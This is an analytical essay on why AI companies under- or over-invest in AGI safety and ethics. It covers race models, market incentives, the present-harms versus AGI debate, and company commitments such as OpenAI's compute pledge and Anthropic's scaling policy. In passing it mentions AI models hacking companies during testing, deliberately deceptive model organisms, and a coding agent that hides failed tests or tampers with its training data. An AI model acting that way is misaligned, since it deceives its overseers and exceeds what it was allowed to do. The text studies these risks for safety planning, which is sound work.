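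The calculation is too simple because it assumes that a company cares only about its owners' money. The catastrophe would also harm executives and shareholders personally. A pension fund with shares across the whole economy would lose on its other holdings, so it has reason to want safeguards even if they cost the AI company more than they save it. Companies may also have other duties. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly.

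AI companies continue their work despite knowing about the danger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10–25%. Häggström suggests that leaders continue partly because of market incentives and partly because they think someone else will build the technology anyway. They may also believe that their own company ought to build it first, or that it can handle the danger. If he is right, changing the financial incentives would help but would not be enough.

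### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues counted safety papers and also asked why a company would want to do each kind of research. They considered whether the work improves the company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grow.

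The table applies their analysis to one near-term task (training on human feedback) and one AGI task (building deliberately deceptive models, known as model organisms).

| Incentive | Training on human feedback | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The chatbot offends users less often | Customers rarely notice, and news of a deceptive model could alarm the public |
| Regulation | The chatbot gives fewer answers that the law may prohibit, such as hate speech | Evidence of danger could lead to new rules or make the company easier to sue |
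| Usefulness | The chatbot understands and follows requests better | The models are too simple to teach much about improving products |

Human feedback does well on all three, while model organisms do badly. The legal risk is especially perverse because a company can reduce it by not researching how its models could deceive people. If the company's own research shows how they could, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when one does.

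The same difference appears within research on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favor rating a chatbot's answers, because it improves the product quickly, over research on debates between AI systems, which could take years to become useful.

Some AGI safeguards would make the product worse. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue its goals persistently, and researchers worry that the same tendencies could lead an advanced system to seek power. Restricting these tendencies could remove much of what customers would pay for.

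Regulation can encourage companies to run safety tests without ensuring that the tests are good. If a company must pass a test before releasing a model, it has a reason to design the test itself and make it easy. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because companies may choose the testers with the easiest tests.

Rules about present harms can also support work on more severe ones. Research on "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a trained model, first attracted interest because of privacy rules such as the EU's right to erasure. Researchers have since used it to reduce a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to the level of random guessing, with little loss of general ability.

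Some of what Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 seems to be happening. They expected companies to work more on power-seeking once their systems began to show it, and thought that research on controlling untrustworthy AI could grow if it proved promising. The Los Angeles Times reports that by September 2026, AI models had hacked companies and broken into government websites during testing. Controlling AI agents is now partly a product problem, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. But they get this incentive only once their systems misbehave, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

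Delaney and colleagues' prediction that companies would find model organisms unattractive looks less accurate. Leading developers now mentor outside researchers on the subject. Anthropic's researchers pioneered it, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that the company might continue the work against its incentives. A company's values can therefore influence its research, at least while the work is inexpensive.

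### How a race makes caution expensive

A developer without competitors could delay a product and still sell it later, but in a race another company may take the market first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

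A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

For a company with limited assets, e could be close to 1, because bankruptcy is the worst that can happen to it in either case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Distrust between companies also raises e. Häggström traces OpenAI's founding partly to distrust of DeepMind, and the founding of Anthropic and xAI to distrust of OpenAI.

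Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all have chosen the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. However, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and would now win with a riskier system, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

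s = μ/(en)

If that value is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Teams choose less safety when there are more of them or more enmity between them, and more safety when μ is larger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams cut their precautions more to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so it takes the most risk when the second team is close behind.

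The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated with the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*. At that value, a team gains as much from dropping all its precautions as from moving halfway up the range of capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
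| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, adding teams always increases the risk, and so does telling teams how capable they are. There are exceptions at other values. If skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When skill and enmity both matter little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

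Developers sell access to their models and publish test scores, so they know a good deal about each other's capabilities and are probably closest to the last column. The harmful information in the model is about capability, so this is not a reason to keep safety practices secret. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

The model has one race with one winner and no customers or regulators, so its percentages are not forecasts. It shows how each team can act sensibly and still take risks that all of them would rather avoid. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company has told investors that it will not pace its development alone and that most such measures have to apply across the industry.

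### When rewards and penalties help

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied how developers might change a race by rewarding or punishing each other. In their model, two developers compete over many rounds. A developer that follows safety precautions pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while one that ignores them pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, v. The winner gets a large prize, which developers share if they finish together. With probability p, a developer that ignored precautions has a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

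If the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on the risk:

- Above 1 − 1/(3v), developers choose safety without any outside pressure.
- Between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), both would do better if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- Below 1 − 1/v, developers do better as a group by racing, and they race.

If ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), the boundaries for p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses the prize, are 33% and 78%. The lower boundary comes from comparing two safe developers with two unsafe ones. The unsafe pair finish v times as fast but keep the prize with probability 1 − p, so safety is better for both developers if v(1 − p) is less than 1. The upper boundary is much higher because an unsafe developer also beats any safe one it meets.

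A safe developer can punish an unsafe one by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, and can reward another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it. Between the two boundaries, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, even when it is inefficient. Rewards work better only when they slow the giver a lot and help the recipient much more.

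When the risk is low, strong punishment can do harm by stopping developers from taking risks that would benefit them all. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the level of risk is unclear and penalties when it is known early on to be high.

That advice needs changing for AGI, because the model counts only losses to the developers. With a speed advantage of 1.5, racing is best for the two developers as a group in the model when the risk of ignoring precautions is below 33%. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% would fall in that range if it measured the risk of ignoring precautions. If we add a loss to everyone else that is 100 times the prize, as with a $100 trillion disaster and a $1 trillion prize, this lower boundary falls to about 0.3%. The upper boundary stays at 78% because the developers' own incentives have not changed. For any risk between 0.3% and 78%, safety is best for society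 but developers have reason to race, which makes the case for penalties much stronger.

### When competition encourages safety

Competition can also make companies spend more on preventing the mistakes their own customers see. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. These could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the paper's main version of this market, the agencies face fines or lost reputation for such mistakes, while the provider is not liable.

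The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. Training makes accidents less frequent, with diminishing returns.

Tsoy finds that the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business that makes fewer expensive mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so part of its gain is a loss to its competitors.

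The provider may spend too little on safety training because the training helps every business that uses the model, while the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. The businesses would together be willing to pay for a safer model, but each negotiates separately. Stronger competition can reduce total safety training because it leaves the businesses with less profit to protect.

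"More than is best" here means more than is best for the industry's profit. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Spending that is too high for the travel industry's profit could still be too low for the passenger who follows the bad advice.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. For AGI, the provider's underinvestment would probably be worse. Travel agencies have a reason to pay for fewer mistakes in their own chatbots, but almost none to pay for research on whether the provider can control next year's model inside its own laboratory.

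### Does safety pay?

If safety were good business, campaigners would only need to show companies how they benefit from it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough safety documentation serves both safety and commercial interests, partly by reducing responsible developers' liability. Other arguments that safety is good business are based on public trust, business customers and recruitment.

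The need to keep users' trust gives companies a good reason to prevent mistakes that people see often. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that the damage from a risky release could make safety more worthwhile in the long run than short-term competition implies. Users can compare chatbots and leave one that repeatedly misleads them. This kind of comparison doesn't show which developer is best at preventing a loss of control, because users would have to see each developer fail several times.

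Developers also share a reputation. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation across the industry. A company can therefore spend money on precautions and still suffer from the failure of a careless competitor, which bears only part of the damage it causes.

Despite commercial pressure, visible warnings can lead a company to give up sales. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company was protecting its reputation and how much it was worried about the danger.

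Business customers reward work on present harms more directly. Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). They also have the power to insist on such models, since two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and neither was tied to a long-term contract.

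AGI safety overlaps only partly with what these customers want. They want a model to follow their instructions, which leaves open the questions of power, gains and consent. Their interests also differ from those of individual users. The New Republic reports that Anthropic, in its filing, describes individuals as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for business sales, while admitting that the effects of regular use on mental health "are not yet fully understood".

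Customers also dislike safeguards that interrupt their work. When OpenAI released Astra, it warned that the model's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks. Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions in its new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer false alarms can be an improvement, but customers notice every interruption and never see the disasters that safeguards prevent. Some customers want safeguards removed altogether. After Anthropic refused the US government's demand to remove some, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

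The main difficulty is that customers cannot buy protection from AGI for themselves. A travel agency that pays more for a reliable chatbot gets fewer mistakes. If it pays more to support the developer most careful about AGI, it faces almost the same risk of catastrophe as a competitor that bought the cheaper model, so each customer would rather let someone else pay for the precaution. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own approach cannot fully reduce.

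An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. This advice treats safety as something that could reduce revenue, even for a company whose brand depends on it.

Recruitment is probably the most promising incentive for developers to attend to AGI ethics. Researchers can judge technical safety work better than most customers can, and once they join a company they see what it does in private. Delaney and colleagues note that research on the inner workings of models may do little for a company's public reputation but can still attract talented staff. Because developers compete for researchers, researchers can ask for things that customers would never pay for.

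The State of AI reports that Coxon, an Anthropic employee who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety, told *The Wall Street Journal* that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving forward. A reputation for safety can also help a company hire researchers who then make its models more capable.

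## Making the case without taking attention from present harms

Researchers who ask a company to work on AGI ethics still have to persuade colleagues and managers that the work is worth doing. The usual objections are that AGI is speculative, that serious people avoid the subject, that talk of it is hype benefiting the companies, and that it distracts from people AI is harming now. These objections are partly right, and a good proposal takes account of them.

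### Is AGI too speculative to plan for?

Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on AI and human rights. They accept that AI poses long-term risks, but object that people who warn about AGI treat its arrival as settled. They think this shifts the debate to how to align superintelligence, when citizens should still be deciding what kinds of AI they want and who may build them.

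They also object to the way some advocates multiply a small chance of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Even at 1%, the result outweighs any benefit to people alive today, so violating somebody's rights hardly counts. Yet the 1% is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, not a frequency measured over many trials, as with coin tosses. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that the method also favours risks that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate to prevent a catastrophe, but this gets much less attention than misaligned AI.

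An advocate can accept most of this and still make a case that doesn't depend on future generations. If AGI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion or so people alive today would be 80 million. The 1% is a judgment, but companies also act on judgments when they order chips to meet demand they can only predict. The advocate doesn't have to set rights aside either, since imposing such a risk on people who never agreed to it is itself a question of rights. Writing "if we build this" instead of "when this arrives" also helps, because it keeps open the choice that Müller and Spielkamp want citizens to have.

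The objection that AGI is too speculative to prepare for is weakest at a company that has set its own deadline for advanced AI. OpenAI has set itself a date for building an automated AI researcher, so it cannot consistently call the consequences too speculative to prepare for.

Concern about losing respectability used to be a bigger obstacle. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wrote that researchers avoided advanced future AI because they might "risk losing our respectability". Early researchers had wrongly predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon. Most of their successors preferred narrow systems they could build and test, and some resented any mention of human-level AI.

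That changed considerably in May 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same wording that July, though only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Some stigma remained, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Still, employees at those three companies can now point out that their chief executive signed the statement.

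### Is it hype that serves the companies?

Those signatures also give critics a reason for suspicion, because executives seldom warn that their own product could kill everyone. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such talk could benefit them. Ordinary hype tends to end in disappointment within a few years, but "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it now and investors keep paying. It also makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the rightful guardians of humanity's future.

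Müller and Spielkamp also argue that extinction risk costs a company nothing in the near term, since either AI remains controllable and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. They conclude that safety research lets a company look responsible while it avoids accountability for harms that could cost it money. Economists also start from the limit on what a company can lose, but conclude that companies will do too little about catastrophic risk. Both can be right if companies talk a lot about catastrophe but spend too little on preventing it.

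A warning about AGI can be accurate even if it benefits the person who gives it. Some promises about AGI have also become easier to check. OpenAI set a date for its automated research intern and said what the system would have to do, although OpenAI itself judged whether it had succeeded. The best reply to the criticism that AGI warnings are hype is to propose work that commits company resources and that outsiders can inspect, such as paying an independent group to test a model before staff use it widely. An essay by the chief executive about the dangers of superintelligence would not meet that standard. People who dislike private companies acting as guardians of humanity's future already care about who holds power, which is one of the main questions in AGI ethics.

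### Does AGI distract from people being harmed now?

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known version of this argument in 2016. In the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI, such as discrimination at work and in the courts. Crawford wrote that the people most worried about superintelligence were mainly affluent white men, who perhaps had little else to fear from AI. Boing Boing quotes the article's conclusion that "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here."

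Later that year Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* that hospitals and courts were already using AI without an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. One of their examples is a system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It usually worked well, but it told doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The system had learned from records of people who needed further care, and patients with asthma rarely appeared in them because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Finding the error required studying how the hospital worked. Crawford and Calo want far more research of this kind, and they worry that concern about hypothetical disasters draws researchers away from it.

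Silva goes further, arguing that a definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. Judging by titles and abstracts, 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in that study mentioned race and none named Black communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the danger as "deferred justice", in which fairness waits until someone has dealt with speculative risks.

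The distraction argument holds only if work on advanced AI and work on present harms compete for something. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered media attention, funding and talent. Press coverage of advanced AI was so alarmist that Krakovna would have been happy for it to stop. Most of the funding came from separate donors who would not have paid for the other kind of work, and few researchers had moved from one to the other. This was a fair reply in 2018, when donors paid for much of the work on advanced AI, but it is less convincing for a developer that divides a single pool of computing power among different uses.

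Public concern could also be limited. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

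One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

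The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. An effect counts as significant here if it remained so after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 in February, significant | +0.25, significant |
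| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 in February, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 in May, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 in May, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harm. The 0.42 fall in that concern is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Whichever headlines they had read, people in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

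This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or misinformation, but it is much weaker evidence about companies. Participants saw five headlines in one survey, whereas a company's staff may hear about AGI every day for years. More importantly, participants could give every harm the highest rating, but a manager with ten engineers cannot assign all of them to both bias and AGI.

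Research on other threats suggests that the difference between attention and worry matters. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A company's budget is more like attention than worry, because money spent on one problem is not available for another.

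There is little direct evidence about companies. Müller and Spielkamp looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found fewer research openings on effects on society than on scenarios they consider speculative. But advertisements only show vacancies, so a company with a large, settled team on present harms could appear to neglect them. The decline in company research on bias also doesn't show that AGI work displaced it. Advocates for AGI ethics should still assume that displacement can happen and plan their work to avoid it.

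### Changing what developers want

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways to influence AI developers. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations or financial incentives, constrain or reward developers whether or not they want to build safe and beneficial AI, while intrinsic measures make them want to build it. Baum thinks researchers have concentrated on extrinsic measures even though intrinsic ones matter at least as much.

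How people react to a rule can decide whether it works. Most dog owners obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce these laws. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, because it would turn the act into a protest about free speech. In a company, engineers who see an AGI review as pointless paperwork could complete every form and learn nothing from it. Engineers who helped design the review are more likely to report something the form does not cover.

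Baum's intrinsic measures include making concern for society a norm among developers, choosing messengers they respect, framing the message to appeal to them, and stigmatizing harmful work. Stigma seems the riskiest because people may defend their work when accused instead of changing it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. A test of messages with 1,063 people supported their view that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Advocates who talk only about those subjects may win more support, but persuading a manager to protect users' mental health gives that manager no reason to fund research on the moral status of AI.

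In a 2018 paper, Baum proposes a reconciliation between "presentists," who want attention on current AI, and "futurists," who want it on radically more powerful AI. Baum thinks it is more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who develop it for the good of society. People in the second group can disagree about which effects matter most and still cooperate on norms, technical research and policy.

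Because most AI researchers work on current systems, Baum recommends starting with norms about present issues such as discrimination and medical safety. These norms could carry over to AGI in two ways. First, they could last until AGI is built, so that people who care about the effects of current AI would also care about the effects of AGI. Baum compares them to norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted even though neither problem has gone away. Second, some people may begin to think about ethics more generally and conclude that future generations matter.

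Baum's example from technical research is a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. Dario Amodei, one of its authors, considered the problems relevant to both current and future AI and said people in both camps had praised the paper. In policy, work on current AI gives lawyers and officials technical knowledge they will need later.

### Have the norms carried over?

The evidence since 2018 only partly supports Baum. In the AI Safety Index, the three companies with the best grades for current harms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were also the only three to avoid an F for existential safety. We would expect this if concern for society carried over from current harms to existential safety, but these companies also have more money and face more scrutiny than most of the others. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did only slightly worse on current harms and still got an F for existential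 safety.

Concern about extreme risks has sometimes extended to present harms. The Future of Life Institute, which published Krakovna's essay, exists to reduce extreme risks. In March 2026 it began a project with Florida to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers remain divided. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that much of the contact between camps depended on a few people. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from their data, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 89.7%. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that 95.4% of papers did not engage seriously with the other camp. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other camp's framing outright.

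If Baum's first mechanism were strong, researchers who worked on bias would have turned to AGI as forecasts put its arrival sooner. Nobody seems to have tracked individual researchers to see whether they did. But the decline in bias research suggests that a company can't count on a norm about present harms to last without support, let alone to lead to work on AGI.

There is more agreement to build on than these divisions suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, 272 experts each chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, on 26.8% of the lists, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found doubts in papers from both camps about whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to, and broad agreement that competition undermines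 precautions.

### Proposing work inside a company

Managers are more likely to approve a proposal that asks for a specific piece of work than one that asks them to take AGI seriously. The following procedure also lets them see any resources the work would take from present-harm teams before they approve it.

1. Describe one possible failure and the decision it should affect. For example, a coding agent might hide failed tests, and the company should find out before letting it help train another model.
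2. Ask whether the work would be worth doing if models never became more capable, and then whether it would be worth doing if the company had already fixed every present harm. Work that passes both tests serves both aims.
3. List the people and computing power required and say where they would come from. Ask the teams that handle present harms what they would lose.
4. Choose a presenter whom the audience trusts, such as an engineer who has run a product launch, and give the real reason for the work. If managers approve AGI research because they expect a better product, they may cancel it when the product doesn't improve.
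5. Say which result would change the decision. Set a date for checking that result, and check on the same day whether staffing for present harms has fallen.

The two tests in step 2 sort common tasks as follows.

| Task | Value for present harms | Value for AGI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Finds chatbots that encourage self-harm | Finds agents that tamper with research systems |
| Outside testing | Checks claims about bias and misuse | Checks claims about control |
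| Honesty of models | Reduces flattery and invented answers | Helps people supervise what an agent has done |
| Limits on who can command an automated research staff | Little | Prevents a few people from gaining extreme power |
| Moral status of AI systems | Little | Guides how the company trains, copies and deletes models |
| Plans for sharing gains | Little | Prepares for the loss of wages across the economy |
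| Bias tests for hiring tools | Protects job applicants | Little |
| Limits on imitating election candidates | Protects voters | Little |
| Help for teenagers in crisis | Protects users | Little |

The first three tasks serve both aims only if someone designs them to. An incident form built to record which customer was harmed has no place to report an agent that altered its own training data. An honesty test of general-knowledge questions may not reveal whether a coding agent lies about its work. Incident reporting is a particularly good area for the camps to cooperate on, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers trying to connect the two fields rarely address the questions about reporting that safety papers raise.

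A safeguard can also help one group and harm another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. Before adopting a safeguard for AGI, a company should therefore test how it affects the people its bias team already worries about. Likewise, when a fairness measure might weaken security, the company should test for that before adopting it.

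### Why AGI ethics needs its own budget

Work that addresses both present harms and AGI ethics is the easiest to approve, so a company could do a lot of it and conclude it has dealt with AGI ethics without having a plan for concentrated power, moral status or the distribution of gains. If these subjects share a budget with urgent product problems, the product problems will get the money nearly every time.

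Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff and 20,000 units of computing power. It assigns 100 people and 1,000 units to ethics and safety, and next year it can add 20 people and 200 units. It might divide them like this:

| Work | Staff now | Staff next year | Computing units now | Computing units next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms only | 50 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Both aims | 40 | 48 | 500 | 540 |
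| Control of future models | 10 | 12 | 200 | 330 |
| Power, moral status and gains | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The additions amount to 1% of the company's technical staff and 1% of its computing power, both taken from planned growth in product and capability work. Of the ten people in the new team, four could work on power, three on moral status and three on sharing gains. The team needs little computing power, mostly for experiments on moral status. By the end of the year, it should have written down who may give orders to an automated research staff, which findings would change how the company treats its models, and what share of its gains the company would give up and to whom.

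Now suppose newspapers report in March that the company's chatbot has encouraged users to harm themselves, and managers need ten more people for six months. The new team is the obvious place to find them because it has no launch to meet, but it would lose half its work for the year. If the team has a separate budget, managers have to borrow first from product teams and then from the 48 people whose work serves both aims. The same rule protects the 50 people working on present harms if a new model shows signs of deceiving its developer.

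If the company refuses to add any positions, the advocate can look for product work that the company has labelled as safety and ask for some of the people doing it instead. Keeping 50 people on present harms may not be enough if the number of users doubles, because they will have about twice as many complaints to investigate. Their budget should therefore grow with the use of the product.

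## Writing company commitments that hold under pressure

A separate budget protects work on AGI ethics only until managers write the next budget. A company can protect the work for longer by publicly promising to do it, because cutting it would then mean breaking that promise in front of staff, investors and regulators. Developers have made several such promises since 2023, and some have rewritten theirs as they became more expensive to keep.

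### Four kinds of promise

The simplest promise is to spend a stated share of money, staff or computing power on a particular kind of work. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to apply a safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability level. A pause commitment goes further, because the company promises to stop training or release when the required safeguards aren't ready. A public goal is weaker than any of these. The company sets a target and date and reports its progress, but does not promise to succeed.

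| Promise | What it forces | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources | Spending before anyone has proved a danger | People who can see the internal accounts | The company never defines the total, or the total outgrows the pledge |
| If-then commitment | Work on safeguards before a launch | Outsiders can often test the safeguard, but rarely see the evidence about the threshold | Nobody can say for certain whether a model has crossed the threshold |
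| Pause commitment | A delay, or a hurry to finish the safeguards | Outsiders may notice a late release, but not a halted training run | Competitors carry on and the company changes its terms |
| Public goal | A plan, and an explanation if the company misses the date | Anyone can read the progress report, but the company marks its own work | The company sets easy goals or replaces them |

The right kind of commitment depends on the question. If-then and pause commitments suit questions of control because a company can test, at least roughly, what a model can do. Capability tests can't settle who should command an automated research staff or how a company should share its gains. For those questions, committing a share of resources or promising a written answer by a fixed date makes more sense than a safety framework, which deals mostly with misuse and loss of control.

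### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much more capable than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had dissolved the team by the time the story appeared, so it was unclear who was responsible for keeping the pledge.

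One of *Fortune*'s sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until a large final allocation. In a growing company, these readings would give the team very different amounts of computing power. Suppose the company has 1,000 units in the first year and doubles its total every year. The table shows the team's share of each year's total.

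| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 50 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 10 units a year for three years, then 170 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Under the last interpretation, managers could refuse nearly every request for three years without breaking the promise. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver. It had not promised to publish a running total, and outsiders learned of the problem only because people talked to a reporter.

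### How Anthropic's safety levels worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund call it the first framework of its kind in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time. If a model became able to help people create biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to move up to ASL-3, which required stronger barriers to misuse and to theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

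Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards such capable models would need. It expected to define those levels later.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said the ASL-3 requirement had pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model answers and block dangerous content. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in total, besides Anthropic, that have done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same ideas.

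This is Anthropic's own account of its success, but the classifiers exist and outsiders can try to break them. They are also the easiest case for an if-then commitment, because the threat was specific, the company could build the safeguard alone, and customers lost little.

Other parts of the policy loosened well before 2026, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows.

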